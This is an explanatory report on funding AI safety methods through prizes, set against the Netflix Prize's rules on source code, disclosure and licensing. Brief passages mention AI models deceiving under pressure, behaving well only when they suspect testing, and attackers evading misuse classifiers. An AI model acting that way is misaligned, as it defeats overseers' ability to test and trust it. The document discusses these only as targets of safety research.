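# Prize competitions for AI safety methods and the Netflix Prize rules on source code, disclosure and licensing

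## What is a prize for a safety method, and how does it differ from a bug bounty?

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Much of its practical output consists of safety methods, which are techniques for making an AI system safer or for testing whether it is safe. The companies that build the most capable systems develop many of these methods. Universities, non-profit groups and independent researchers develop others, and governments and charities have tried several ways of paying them to do so, including method prizes. In a method prize, a sponsor states a goal, sets the rules and puts up the money. Entrants try to reach the goal with their own techniques, and the sponsor pays whoever succeeds once the work is done.

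### Three examples of safety methods

A misuse classifier checks whether a user's request is harmful before the main AI model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one from Astroware AI. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to block and allow, with 46 policies split into 2,940 subcategories. They used these rules to generate artificial requests for training the classifier. For each harmful subcategory, they also generated matching harmless requests that keep the topic and alarming vocabulary but change what the user wants, so that the classifier has to learn intent instead of relying on keywords. Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller of its two versions wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

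Other methods change the main model itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to invent training procedures against ten kinds of bad behaviour. One was deception, which they define as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. Each procedure is a program that retrains a small model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate evaluator then works out, for each benchmark, how much of the possible improvement the training achieved:

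closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale ending at 1 has closed half the gap to the maximum score. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of three to five such fractions, so a procedure that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall. The evaluator also disqualifies any procedure that clearly damages the model's general ability. A sponsor could use a target like this for a method prize with little change.

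The third example is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by two research organisations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which asks an AI model to solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its questions cover methods that could serve either medicine or weapons but exclude explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore indicates relevant knowledge but does not establish that a model could guide someone through an attack. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that CWM, an open model, scored roughly level with human experts on this test and on a sister test about human pathogens. In the Beam comparison, the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on a July 2026 release of the sister test. A test that no longer distinguishes the best models needs a successor,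 and writing one requires funding.

These methods differ in how much harm disclosing their details could do. A full description of a misuse classifier helps an attacker find wording that evades it. If test questions leak, a developer can train on them, deliberately or not, and the score then means little. The deception training seems the least risky to disclose, although someone could run the same procedure with its objective reversed.

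### Rewards for flaws and rewards for methods

The phrase "safety bounty" can refer to either a flaw bounty or a method prize. A flaw bounty pays for the report of a fault in an existing system, whereas a method prize pays for a technique that did not exist before, or that nobody had shown to work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used the phrase in a report written in the first half of 2023 for flaw bounties that reward members of the public, or approved researchers, for identifying problems in powerful AI systems. These are modelled on bug bounties in computer security, in which a company announces which of its systems outsiders may test and how. An outsider who finds a fault reports it with the steps needed to reproduce it, and the company pays once its developers confirm the fault.

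Most of the standing programmes are flaw bounties, though there seems to be no proper count of bounties and method prizes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run channels for reporting vulnerabilities in their own products, and OpenAI added a public bounty for safety faults in March 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes these channels among the twelve reporting systems it compares. It defines a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a written or implied policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A better way of training models would still fall outside that definition.

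Most method prizes are single contests. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a current one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to predict how an AI system will behave from its internal workings, because a clever system might behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. The contest poses a much simpler version of this problem. Entrants receive the internal numbers of a small, randomly generated neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs as accurately as possible, within a fixed limit on computation. The prize pool for the later rounds is at least $100,000, which ARC divides between the best-performing entry and the algorithmic contribution it likes best among those described in a technical report.

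Bug bounties and prizes for safety methods raise different problems of secrecy. A flaw in ordinary software is dangerous until someone repairs it, so the finder usually publishes it only after the affected developer has had time to respond, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Rethink Priorities expected this to work less well for AI, where faults are harder to fix quickly. With a safety method, there may be no repair to wait for. If a description of a classifier helps people evade it, the description will keep helping them for as long as the classifier is in use. But a good method is more useful when more developers adopt it, and they need to know how it works to do so.

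### Grants and prizes

A sponsor who wants new methods can also choose the researchers first and give them a grant, which commits money to a proposal before anyone knows the result. Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* calls this "push" funding and payment for finished work "pull" funding.

The largest recent example of the first sort is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. Alignment here means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the capability of the team, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million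 from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for summer 2026, but the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Under the terms in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund decides beforehand who will be paid and for what, but it normally pays monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and a team could deliver a research paper, code, a prototype or a mixture. If a team meets its milestones, the fund covers its costs even if the method turns out to be poor. The arrangement also favours people with a record because, according to the same document, applicants without evidence of having delivered work in the field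 are less likely to be approved.

A prize moves the risk to the entrants, who work unpaid and may get nothing, and it lets the sponsor ignore their credentials. Delaney thinks this suits problems where nobody can predict the winner and solutions are easy to check. Delaney thinks hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips meets those conditions fairly well. Alignment as a whole does not, because nobody can yet describe in enough detail what a solution would look like. Delaney also thinks prizes benefit from publicity, so public prizes are a poor fit for sensitive areas. That is a serious objection to using them for something like a misuse classifier, although a sponsor can publicize the contest without publicizing the winning entry.

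Cheap AI labour strengthens the case for paying by result, at least where a good benchmark exists. The agents that Chen and colleagues used cost about $4 an hour to run, against the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, and the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced people on all seven problems that the people attempted. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, if candidate methods are becoming this cheap to produce, a sponsor gains less from guessing who will have a good idea and more from having a test that identifies good ideas. Hilton and colleagues encourage entrants to use AI models, and one of their reasons for holding the contest is to see what those models can do.

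Many programmes fall between the two forms. In March 2026, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs announced a lie-detection contest (*Red Team*). Teams whose proposals to build a dataset of lies told by AI models were accepted would receive a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 of computing, plus $15,000 if the dataset met a specification agreed with the organisers. Other teams would then build detectors and test them on this data. By contrast, Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 for alignment research already finished, following $27,000 in July, with no target set beforehand. Harms hopes that regular awards will draw people towards such work. Without a stated goal, though, researchers have only one fund manager's preferences to guide them.

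### What a winner can hand over

A method is not a single object, and a sponsor can ask for some parts of it and leave others with the entrant. For a misuse classifier the parts look like this:

| Part | What it consists of | What someone can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The thought that each harmful example should have a harmless twin | Start their own research in that direction |
| Method description | A written account of the steps, settings and construction of the data | Rebuild the classifier, given skill and computing power |
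| Source code | The human-readable program that carries out the method | Repeat the training without working out the details again |
| Trained weights | The numbers that training produced, which determine the classifier's judgements | Run it at once, or search in private for requests that it misses |
| Data | The example requests and their labels | Train a different classifier, or look for gaps in coverage |
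| Legal permission | A licence from the owner | Use the other parts lawfully, after obtaining them |

Developers already release these parts separately. Anthropic published its approach to constitutional classifiers in 2025 but kept the trained weights private. Astroware AI followed that approach, wrote its own constitution, generated its own data and released the resulting weights publicly. The system described in *HaloGuard 1.0* checks only users' requests, while Anthropic's also checks the model's answers, so it isn't a replica. It is still good evidence that a description can be enough for a competent outsider to build a working system of the same type.

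A more complete description reveals more of the method. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, every method came with a short paper written before any results. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. A sponsor who wants a reliable description needs some check of this sort, and a better check also leads to fuller disclosure.

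Contests can also set different disclosure rules for code and data. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, entrants uploaded programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers' platform scored the programs on test data that stayed private, but the top ten teams had to publish their code under an open licence to appear in the final ranking. The rules of the Netflix Prize, the film-rental company's 2006 to 2009 contest for better film recommendations, instead distinguished between what the judges saw and what the public could read.

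Four legal terms recur in contest rules about who may use a method. A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright gives the author of a text or program control over copying it, but does not cover the idea behind it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. A non-exclusive licence lets someone use something while its owner remains free to use it and to license it to others.

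The Alignment Project's terms are an example of the last of these. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, researchers own whatever they develop, while the fund receives a worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence that it can pass on to others. The funders decide limits on publication separately, case by case. Permission to use a method doesn't depend on whether the method is published. A company may hold a licence to a method that its owner has never published, and anyone may read a patent for a method that they have no right to use.

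A contest's disclosure rule sets what entrants must reveal, to whom and when. In a contest for a film recommender, a careless rule costs somebody money. In one for a misuse classifier, it may show attackers how to evade the classifier, while a rule that is too strict may deter good entrants or prevent other developers from using the method. A sponsor considering a prize for sensitive safety work therefore needs to find out whether a prize can bring out good methods and whether its rules can keep the sensitive details from spreading.

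## What did the Netflix Prize rules require winners to hand over?

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' one-to-five-star film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Under *The Netflix Prize Rules* (Netflix, 2006), a team that reached the target had one week to give the judges a description of its method "along with all source code". A winner also had to license the method to Netflix, which would then publish the description but not the code.

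The Netflix Prize rules demanded source code, but only in the fine print on judging, and summaries of the contest often leave it out. A passage in the newsletter Normcore Tech, for example, says the rules "only stipulated" a non-exclusive licence. The mistake is easy to make because Netflix hardly mentioned code to a general audience. Its launch announcement, which a blogger reposted as *Watch a Movie* (2006), promised a detailed description of the winning approach. InternetNews' report *Netflix Offers $1M For Innovation* mentioned the description and a licence. Even the rules begin with a list of terms "in a nutshell" that requires winners to share their method with Netflix, license it and describe it to the world. Netflix did apply the code requirement. When the contest closed, a company spokesman explained in The New York Times' *Netflix Challenge Ends, But Winner Is in Doubt* (2009) that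 in-house researchers and outside experts still had to go through the submitted code.

### Registration, data and scoring

Entry was free. Each team registered online, accepted the rules, named a leader, and gave every member's name, email address, affiliation and country. Netflix promised not to reveal anyone's identity unless their team won a prize. It excluded its own staff and their families, along with residents of Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea, Myanmar, Sudan and the Canadian province of Quebec. Employees and students had to check whether their employer or university allowed them to enter and to keep any prize money.

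Registered teams could download more than 100 million ratings, which over 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 titles. Netflix had removed the customers' names and replaced their account numbers with random ones. It had also deleted or altered some ratings and dates, to make it harder to draw conclusions about its customers. Teams could use the data for research but not for business, and could not pass the data on.

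Netflix supplied another list of over 2.8 million customer-film pairs, with the date of each rating but not the rating itself. Entrants had to predict every missing rating and upload the predictions to the contest website. Until an entrant came within reach of a prize, Netflix received only these predictions, not the program that made them. In Stanford's 2026 contest on predicting AI systems' answers, by contrast, entrants had to upload the program itself.

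The website scored each file by its root mean squared error, or RMSE, which measures how far the predictions fall from the real ratings:

RMSE = √[ sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings ]

Suppose three customers gave a film 4, 2 and 5 stars, and a program had predicted 3.5, 3 and 4.5. The errors are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which average 0.5, so the RMSE is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Another program might predict the first two ratings exactly and miss the last by two stars. Its errors also add up to two stars, but its RMSE is higher, at the square root of 4/3, or about 1.15, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

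Crude guesses do fairly well on this measure. A commenter on Greg Linden's *Netflix offers $1M prize for improved recs* (2006) calculated that predicting three stars for everything gave an RMSE of 1.31 on a practice portion of the data, and that predicting each film's average rating lowered it to 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that Netflix used for judging, which Feuerverger (2012) estimates was roughly 9.5% better than using the film averages. To win, a team had to lower Cinematch's score by 10%, to 0.8572, which was about the same improvement that Cinematch had made over the film averages.

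### The quiz score and the test score

Netflix randomly divided the withheld ratings into two parts, called "quiz" and "test", and did not tell entrants which ratings were in which. It posted every team's quiz score on a public leaderboard but kept the test scores secret and used them to decide who qualified.

Netflix made the split because teams could learn something about the hidden ratings from their scores. A team could upload the same predictions twice and, the second time, add half a star to every prediction for a horror film. If the score improved, the original predictions for horror films had been too low on average. By repeating this with other groups of films and customers, the team could fit its predictions to the quiz ratings without getting any better at predicting new ones. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges that entrants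 could in some circumstances have used the scores to game the system, and gives this as the reason Netflix scored each team at most once a day. Netflix also gave teams a small practice set, with Cinematch's score on it, so that they could still test their ideas freely.

The hidden test score made such tuning less useful, because a team that had only learned the quiz ratings would do worse on the test ratings. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist and paid Netflix consultant, had pushed for this separation based on student contests he ran, according to UC San Diego's *Netflix Takes Cues from UCSD Competition* (2006). He also suggested the leaderboard.

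The winner depended on which score counted. The Ensemble finished first on the leaderboard with 0.8553, against 0.8554 for BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. But both teams scored 0.8567 on the test ratings, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), whose author was a member of The Ensemble. The rules awarded a tie to the earlier submission, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes sooner.

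### The thirty-day call

Once a team's quiz score passed the target, Netflix notified all registered entrants that they had 30 days to send in further predictions. This final period could begin no earlier than three months after the launch. Elkan proposed it for two reasons. He argued that telling people the goal is achievable, and seeing who else can reach it, helps to increase knowledge. The extra month also protected the contest against a tactic used in online auctions, in which a bidder waits until the last moment and wins by the smallest possible margin.

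At the end of the month the judges checked the qualifying entries in order of test score, starting with the best. If they could not verify any, the contest would reopen.

Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year for an entry with an error at least 1% lower than the previous winner's, or than Cinematch's in the first year. The disclosure terms were the same, so a team that accepted the money had to explain its method to its rivals while the $1 million was still on offer. The first Progress Prize went to BellKor, a team from AT&T Research that later became part of the winning alliance. Sill entered the contest in 2008 and used BellKor's paper as a guide. He later thought that The Ensemble had probably taken more original work from the winners than they had taken from it.

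### Code for the judges, a description for everyone

Netflix's 2006 rules required every qualifying entrant to deliver its code and description within a week of qualifying, or have its entry disqualified. In practice, Netflix seems to have contacted only the team with the best test score. The Ensemble had also qualified, but Domonkos Tikk, one of its leading members, told The New York Times the day after the contest deadline that the team had heard nothing from Netflix.

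Netflix required the description to be in English, with formulae where necessary, at a level "sufficient for a practitioner in computer science to reproduce the results". The team had to explain substantially every step by which its program learned from the data and made predictions, including how the team chose any adjustable settings. It also had to list any earlier uses of the same techniques and analyse why its method did better than those of previous Progress Prize winners.

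The code had to be the team's own work, or at least its own implementation, and could not depend on third-party software or licences. Netflix did not ask for the trained weights and had little need for them, since it could reproduce them by running the code on its own ratings.

A panel of senior Netflix engineers and independent experts checked the description and code. In 2009 the panel consisted of Elkan, Padhraic Smyth of the University of California, Irvine, and the Netflix engineers Stanley Lanning and Jon Sanders (Netflix, 2009), and the check took several weeks. The rules required them only to make sure that the description and code could reasonably have produced the predictions. The description alone was supposed to be enough to rebuild the method, but nobody had to test this by trying. The AI monitor in Chen and colleagues' experiments applied a stricter test, since it also checked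 the paper for missing details.

There is some evidence that the gap between a published account and a working program mattered. Sill worked from BellKor's prizewinning paper and from papers that other leading teams had published voluntarily, and found that they left out subtleties that separated a working model from a failure. Working out the missing tricks sometimes took weeks. Sill doesn't say which papers left them out, so this doesn't prove that BellKor broke the rule. Writing such an account was also hard. The Ensemble's best entry combined thousands of models in several layers, and Sill worried before the deadline about whether the team could reconstruct what it had done.

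Netflix did not promise in the rules that the judges would keep the code confidential. It committed to publishing the description "but not the source code", which restricts publication but does not limit who else inside the company could read the code.

### The verification licence and the winner's licence

Copying and running someone else's program can infringe copyright, so each team whose entry went to the judges had to grant a verification licence. It allowed Netflix, its contractors and any testing partners to use, review, test and analyse the team's predictions, description and code in connection with the contest. The licence was worldwide, free of charge and irrevocable, so a team could not withdraw it after losing. Entrants also gave up their moral rights in the material. In many countries, these rights let authors insist on being named and object to changes to their work.

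The winner's licence was much broader, and a team had to grant it before receiving the prize money. Netflix could reproduce, distribute and adapt the winning algorithm, and make, use and sell products based on it, without paying anything beyond the prize. Netflix could also have others make such products on its behalf, but it could not otherwise sublicense its rights to other companies. The team kept ownership of the algorithm and could sell licences to anyone.

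Pamela Chestek, who writes about intellectual property licensing, pointed out in *Smart Money in Movies* (2009), written during the contest's final month, that under these terms a competitor such as Blockbuster could in theory license the same algorithm and match Netflix's predictions. Netflix could have demanded ownership, or an exclusive licence for film recommendation, but did not. Chestek thought this was smart, because a share of $1 million split among seven people would not change the lives of established scientists, while the rights to the method might be worth far more. Chestek was guessing about motives, but the public description of the method made exclusivity less valuable anyway, at least where the team held no patent.

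The paperwork was due within 14 days of Netflix's notice to the winner, and payment followed four to six weeks after Netflix declared the result. Where the law allowed it, the winner also had to sign a publicity release letting Netflix advertise the contest using the members' names and pictures, as well as the description and "Application" that made up the entry. The rules do not define "Application". If it includes the program, the release is hard to reconcile with the promise not to publish source code.

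### What the reviewers remembered

A clause between the two licences covers "residuals", meaning the ideas, concepts, know-how and techniques that people remember after working with someone else's material. Netflix could use these for any purpose, forever, without paying royalties. It also did not have to keep people who had seen the code away from related work.

If a team failed verification, it won nothing, and Netflix had no winner's licence to copy its code into Cinematch. But a Netflix engineer on the panel who had read the code and noticed, say, a clever way of handling customers with very few ratings could still write something similar for Cinematch from memory. For a team that hoped to sell its method, this permission was probably the harshest term in the rules, and it applied as soon as the judges had access to the code.

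Netflix may understandably have wanted such a clause because its engineers could already have been working on similar ideas, and a losing entrant could otherwise accuse it of theft whenever Cinematch improved. But the clause would also have protected Netflix if its engineers had learned everything from the entry.

Another line, at the end of a paragraph about amending the rules, seems to contradict the licences by stating that all submitted material will "remain the property of Netflix". An earlier provision gives Netflix ownership of the uploaded predictions, which makes sense. But if Netflix also owned the submitted source code and the rights in it, it would not have needed a licence. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, or a distinction between the copy Netflix received and the rights in its contents. Netflix did not act as the owner, although entrants reading the rules in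 2006 had no assurance of that. In its 2009 press release, Netflix said the winning team had licensed its work to Netflix and was free to license it to other companies.

### How a team could keep its method private

A team that never qualified revealed only its predictions and its quiz score. A qualifying team could also avoid revealing more by not sending its code within the week, but it would lose its claim to the prize. Under the rules, if a winner declined the money, the contest would stay open and the judges would consider another candidate.

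A team could withdraw before handing over its code without revealing how its method worked. If it waited until the judges had finished, it could still refuse the winner's licence and so prevent publication under the prize terms, but it could not revoke the verification licence, and the reviewers could use what they remembered.

This arrangement let people compete for years without deciding whether to disclose anything. They had to choose only once they knew how good their method was and that they would receive $1 million for disclosing it. White, in an essay on the contest's lessons for collaboration, observes that losers might still hope to benefit from their solutions in other ways. But the best method could have remained secret, leaving Netflix with a leaderboard score and a file of predictions.

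### Changes during the contest

Netflix could amend the rules at any time by posting a notice on the website, and contestants accepted any change by continuing to take part. The 2006 rules allowed one submission a week, but Bell and colleagues describe a daily limit, as does Sill. The exclusion of Quebec must also have been dropped, because two of the seven winners, Martin Chabbert and Martin Piotte, came from there. The winner's licence did not change, since the clause Chestek quoted in 2009 has the same wording as in 2006.

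In 2006, Netflix promised to release the withheld ratings after the contest. In the 2009 announcement, it said it would also publish the winning submission through a data archive at the University of California, Irvine.

Netflix had planned carefully for what entrants would reveal to it and to one another, but a damaging disclosure came from its own data. The contest's FAQ was more confident about customers' privacy than the rules were. In it, Netflix answered "No" when asked whether the data held any customer information that should be kept private, and added that even customers who knew all their own ratings and dates probably could not identify themselves reliably. *Netflix Prize*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, reproduces this passage and explains that it was wrong, because some customers could be identified by comparing the data with ratings on the public Internet Movie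 Database.

The table sets out who had access to what under the 2006 terms. "Netflix" here means the company's staff apart from the judges.

| Material | Judges | Netflix | Rival teams | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team members' names | Yes | Yes, from registration | Only if the team won a prize | Only if the team won a prize |
| Quiz score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test score | Yes | Yes | Not during the contest | Not during the contest |
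| Predictions | Yes | Yes, as owner | Not during the contest | Not during the contest |
| Prizewinner's description | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the award | Yes, after the award |
| Prizewinner's source code | Yes | Yes, with a licence to use the algorithm | No | No |
| Code from a team that the judges examined but that won nothing | Yes | For verification, plus use of whatever reviewers remembered | No | No |
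| Code from a team that never submitted it | No | No | No | No |

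## Did the Netflix Prize find useful methods, and do open contests usually do so?

In its first year, the Netflix Prize produced methods that Netflix used for years, but the company never deployed the entry that won the $1 million. Other open contests have had mixed results. On InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems with a cash reward, entrants solved 49 of the 166 problems that two researchers examined.

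### From 8.43% to 10.06%

BellKor won the first Progress Prize in October 2007 by predicting ratings 8.43% more accurately than Cinematch. Its entry blended 107 sets of predictions, and the team reported more than 2,000 hours of work. Progress then slowed sharply, with the next year's winner about 9.4% better than Cinematch. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos took until July 2009 to reach its final 10.06% improvement on the hidden test ratings.

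Much of the later progress came from mergers. Bell and colleagues recall that two pairs of rivals merged near the end of the first year, and that one of the new teams tied BellKor's score about a day before the deadline. BellKor beat it with a last submission, by 8.43% to 8.38%. Another coalition, the Grand Prize Team, later offered membership to anyone who could improve its score. Its founders would keep a third of the $1 million and divide the rest according to how much each newcomer had lowered the error. Sill, who joined by contributing a better way to combine models, says a reduction of 0.0001 in RMSE was worth almost $7,000. In the final month this team merged with another to form The Ensemble, which had about 30 members.

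The winning team was also a merger. It combined BellKor with two Austrian graduate students and two people from Quebec, Chabbert and Piotte, who had full-time jobs and no formal training in machine learning.

### How matrix factorisation predicts a rating

Matrix factorisation was the contest's most influential technique. It became popular after an entrant using the name Simon Funk jumped to fourth place and explained the method in detail on a personal website.

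Imagine a table with a row for every customer and a column for every film. Netflix's table had about 8.5 billion cells, and the contest data filled only 1.2% of them. Matrix factorisation estimates the rest by giving each customer and each film a short list of numbers, or factors. A film's factors represent its traits, and a customer's factors represent how much that person likes those traits. A simple version predicts a rating like this:

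predicted rating = film's average rating + (customer factor 1 × film factor 1) + (customer factor 2 × film factor 2) + …

Suppose a film averages 3.6 stars and has factors of 1.0 and 0.4, while a customer has factors of 0.8 and −0.5. The prediction is 3.6 + 0.8 − 0.2, or 4.2 stars. If the customer gave the film 5 stars, the prediction was 0.8 too low. The program then adds to each customer factor a small fraction of the error multiplied by the matching film factor, and it adjusts the film factors in the same way. If the fraction is one tenth, the customer's factors become 0.88 and −0.468, the film's become 1.064 and 0.36, and the prediction rises to 4.37.

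The program repeats this many times for all the known ratings. Nobody specifies what the factors should mean, but Sill found some easy to interpret. One had teen comedies at one end and old classics such as *Citizen Kane* at the other. With 50 factors for each customer and each film, the program must set about 25 million numbers to fit 100 million ratings, so it cannot memorise the ratings and has to find patterns that many customers share.

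### Why blending lowers the error

Two models that are about equally accurate often make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. For any single rating:

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (difference between the predictions)² / 4

If the true rating is 4 stars and two models predict 3 and 4.5, their squared errors are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. The predictions differ by 1.5 stars, so the formula subtracts 0.5625. This leaves 0.0625, the squared error of the averaged prediction of 3.75. The further apart the two predictions are, the further the squared error of their average falls below the models' average squared error.

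Netflix reported an RMSE of 0.8914 for matrix factorisation alone and 0.8990 for a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Blending the two reduced the error to 0.88. If the blend was close to a simple average, the formula implies that the two models' predictions typically differed by about a third of a star.

For the same reason, an inaccurate model can improve a good blend. Sill describes one that used only the day of the week on which a customer rated a film, since ratings were slightly lower on Mondays. It was nearly useless alone, but it captured an effect the other models had missed. The blends therefore kept growing, and the entry that won in 2009 combined hundreds of models.

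### What Netflix used and what it left out

Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper from inside Netflix, reports that the first Progress Prize winners "gave us the source code", as the rules required. Netflix's engineers then picked out the two strongest components, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Together these were about 7.5% better than Cinematch, which was most of the gain that BellKor had obtained from 107 sets of predictions.

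The engineers still had a good deal of work to do before Netflix could use the two methods. BellKor had built its programs for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the programs could not adapt when customers added new ratings. Netflix solved both problems and was still using the two methods in 2013. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reported that Netflix still predicted ratings with algorithms from the contest.

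Netflix also tested some of the new methods in the 2009 winning entry, but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then it also cared less about predicting ratings. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes Netflix's 2012 explanation. DVD customers chose films days in advance, and Netflix could not see whether they watched them. Streaming customers wanted something to watch at once, and Netflix could see what they started, finished or abandoned. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concluded from the streaming data that there were much better ways to help people choose than looking for a high predicted star rating.

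Sill gave a more favorable account in 2010, writing that Netflix had already adopted many of the techniques in the winning solution and had seen customer loyalty rise. The two accounts are compatible if Sill was counting the first-year methods, which the final blend also contained. The loyalty claim is harder to assess because Sill gives no figure and Netflix was changing in other ways at the time.

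The $1 million prize probably helped Netflix get useful work. It was already on offer in the first year, when the most useful work appeared, and it probably attracted more people than $50,000 would have. But the last 1.6 percentage points took nearly two years and gave Netflix little it could use. A sponsor who wants a working method might do better to set a lower target or divide more of the money among early results.

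### What rivals and other companies learned

Entrants could read the prizewinners' papers, and could also exchange ideas, techniques and sometimes code on an online forum that Netflix set up. Funk explained matrix factorisation even though the rules offered no reward for doing so.

Later work also made the early methods simpler. Chabbert and Piotte built a single model with an RMSE of 0.8713, which equalled that of BellKor's first prizewinning blend. One of their insights was that a customer who rates dozens of films on one day has probably seen most of them long ago, and that some films get higher ratings long after viewing while others get higher ratings just after.

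Companies outside the contest also benefited. Tom Conrad, chief technical officer of the internet radio company Pandora, told IEEE Spectrum that Pandora had built some of the contest's ideas into its own system. Netflix had paid for research that other businesses could use. A company might regret that, but a sponsor of safety research would usually want others to use the results.

### Who solves problems on InnoCentive?

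Jeppesen and Lakhani's *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009) studied 166 problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after years of trying. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a two- or three-page description with criteria for success, then advertised it to as many as 80,000 registered scientists. The average prize was about $30,000. Unlike the Netflix teams, these entrants could not see who else was competing or how well they were doing.

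On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted solutions. The companies judged 49 problems solved, or 29.5%. That is a good result for problems that a company's own laboratory had failed to solve, although the companies chose which problems to post and may have picked those that seemed most suitable for outsiders.

To study who won, Jeppesen and Lakhani also surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies. They asked how far the problem lay from the person's own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After they allowed for hours worked and several other differences, each additional point on this scale raised the chance of winning by about 3.3%. They also estimated that women who submitted a solution were 23.4% more likely to win. They explain these results by arguing that people at the margins of a field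 approach its problems differently.

Both estimates are uncertain. The survey included only 39 winners, of whom seven were women, and the 3.3% estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Entrants rated for themselves how far the problem was from their own field. The companies may also have favoured unfamiliar approaches after their own had failed. These outsiders were not amateurs, since 65% had doctorates and nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on existing solutions. For a safety prize, a surprise winner seems more likely to be a cryptographer or statistician with a useful technique than someone with no technical training.

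### A biology problem for programmers

Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues ran their own contest, described in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013). The human immune system makes antibody genes by joining shorter pieces of DNA, with random changes along the way. Biologists want to work out which pieces a finished gene came from, but existing programs were slow at this.

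The researchers described the problem without the biology. They told entrants that each long string of letters was made of three shorter strings, one from each of three known lists, with some letters added, deleted or changed. Entrants had to identify the three originals quickly and accurately. The researchers supplied one set of examples for practice and kept a second for scoring entries during the contest and a third for the final ranking.

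The researchers offered $6,000 in total on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions. Over two weeks, 122 people, none of them a professional computational biologist, submitted 654 programs. Thirty entrants beat the accuracy of MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and 16 beat a more specialised program that one of the researchers had written. The three fastest programs processed a million sequences in 16 seconds, compared with 2,845 seconds for the specialised program and 15,623 for MegaBLAST.

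The comparison with MegaBLAST somewhat overstates the contest's success, because MegaBLAST is a general tool that nobody had tuned for this task. The specialised program is a fairer comparison, and the fastest entries were 178 times faster than that. The two weeks and the $6,000 also exclude the considerable work the researchers did before the contest to translate the problem and build reliable tests.

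*Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* describes three more contests that produced large gains over established algorithms. Its authors selected them as successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such contests fail.

### Does a larger crowd help?

A contest with more entrants may produce a better winner. If each entrant independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten entrants and about 95% with 300. But each entrant is less likely to win in a larger contest, so some may not try as hard. Extra entrants also add little if everyone tries the same approach, because their chances of success are then not independent.

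In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani measured these effects on TopCoder. The site divided competitors into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same problems and 75 minutes to work on them. Room sizes varied, mostly between 15 and 20, because some people did not turn up. The researchers compared rooms working on the same problem, adjusting for differences in skill, to estimate the effect of one additional rival. Their data covered 9,661 such contests on 645 problems.

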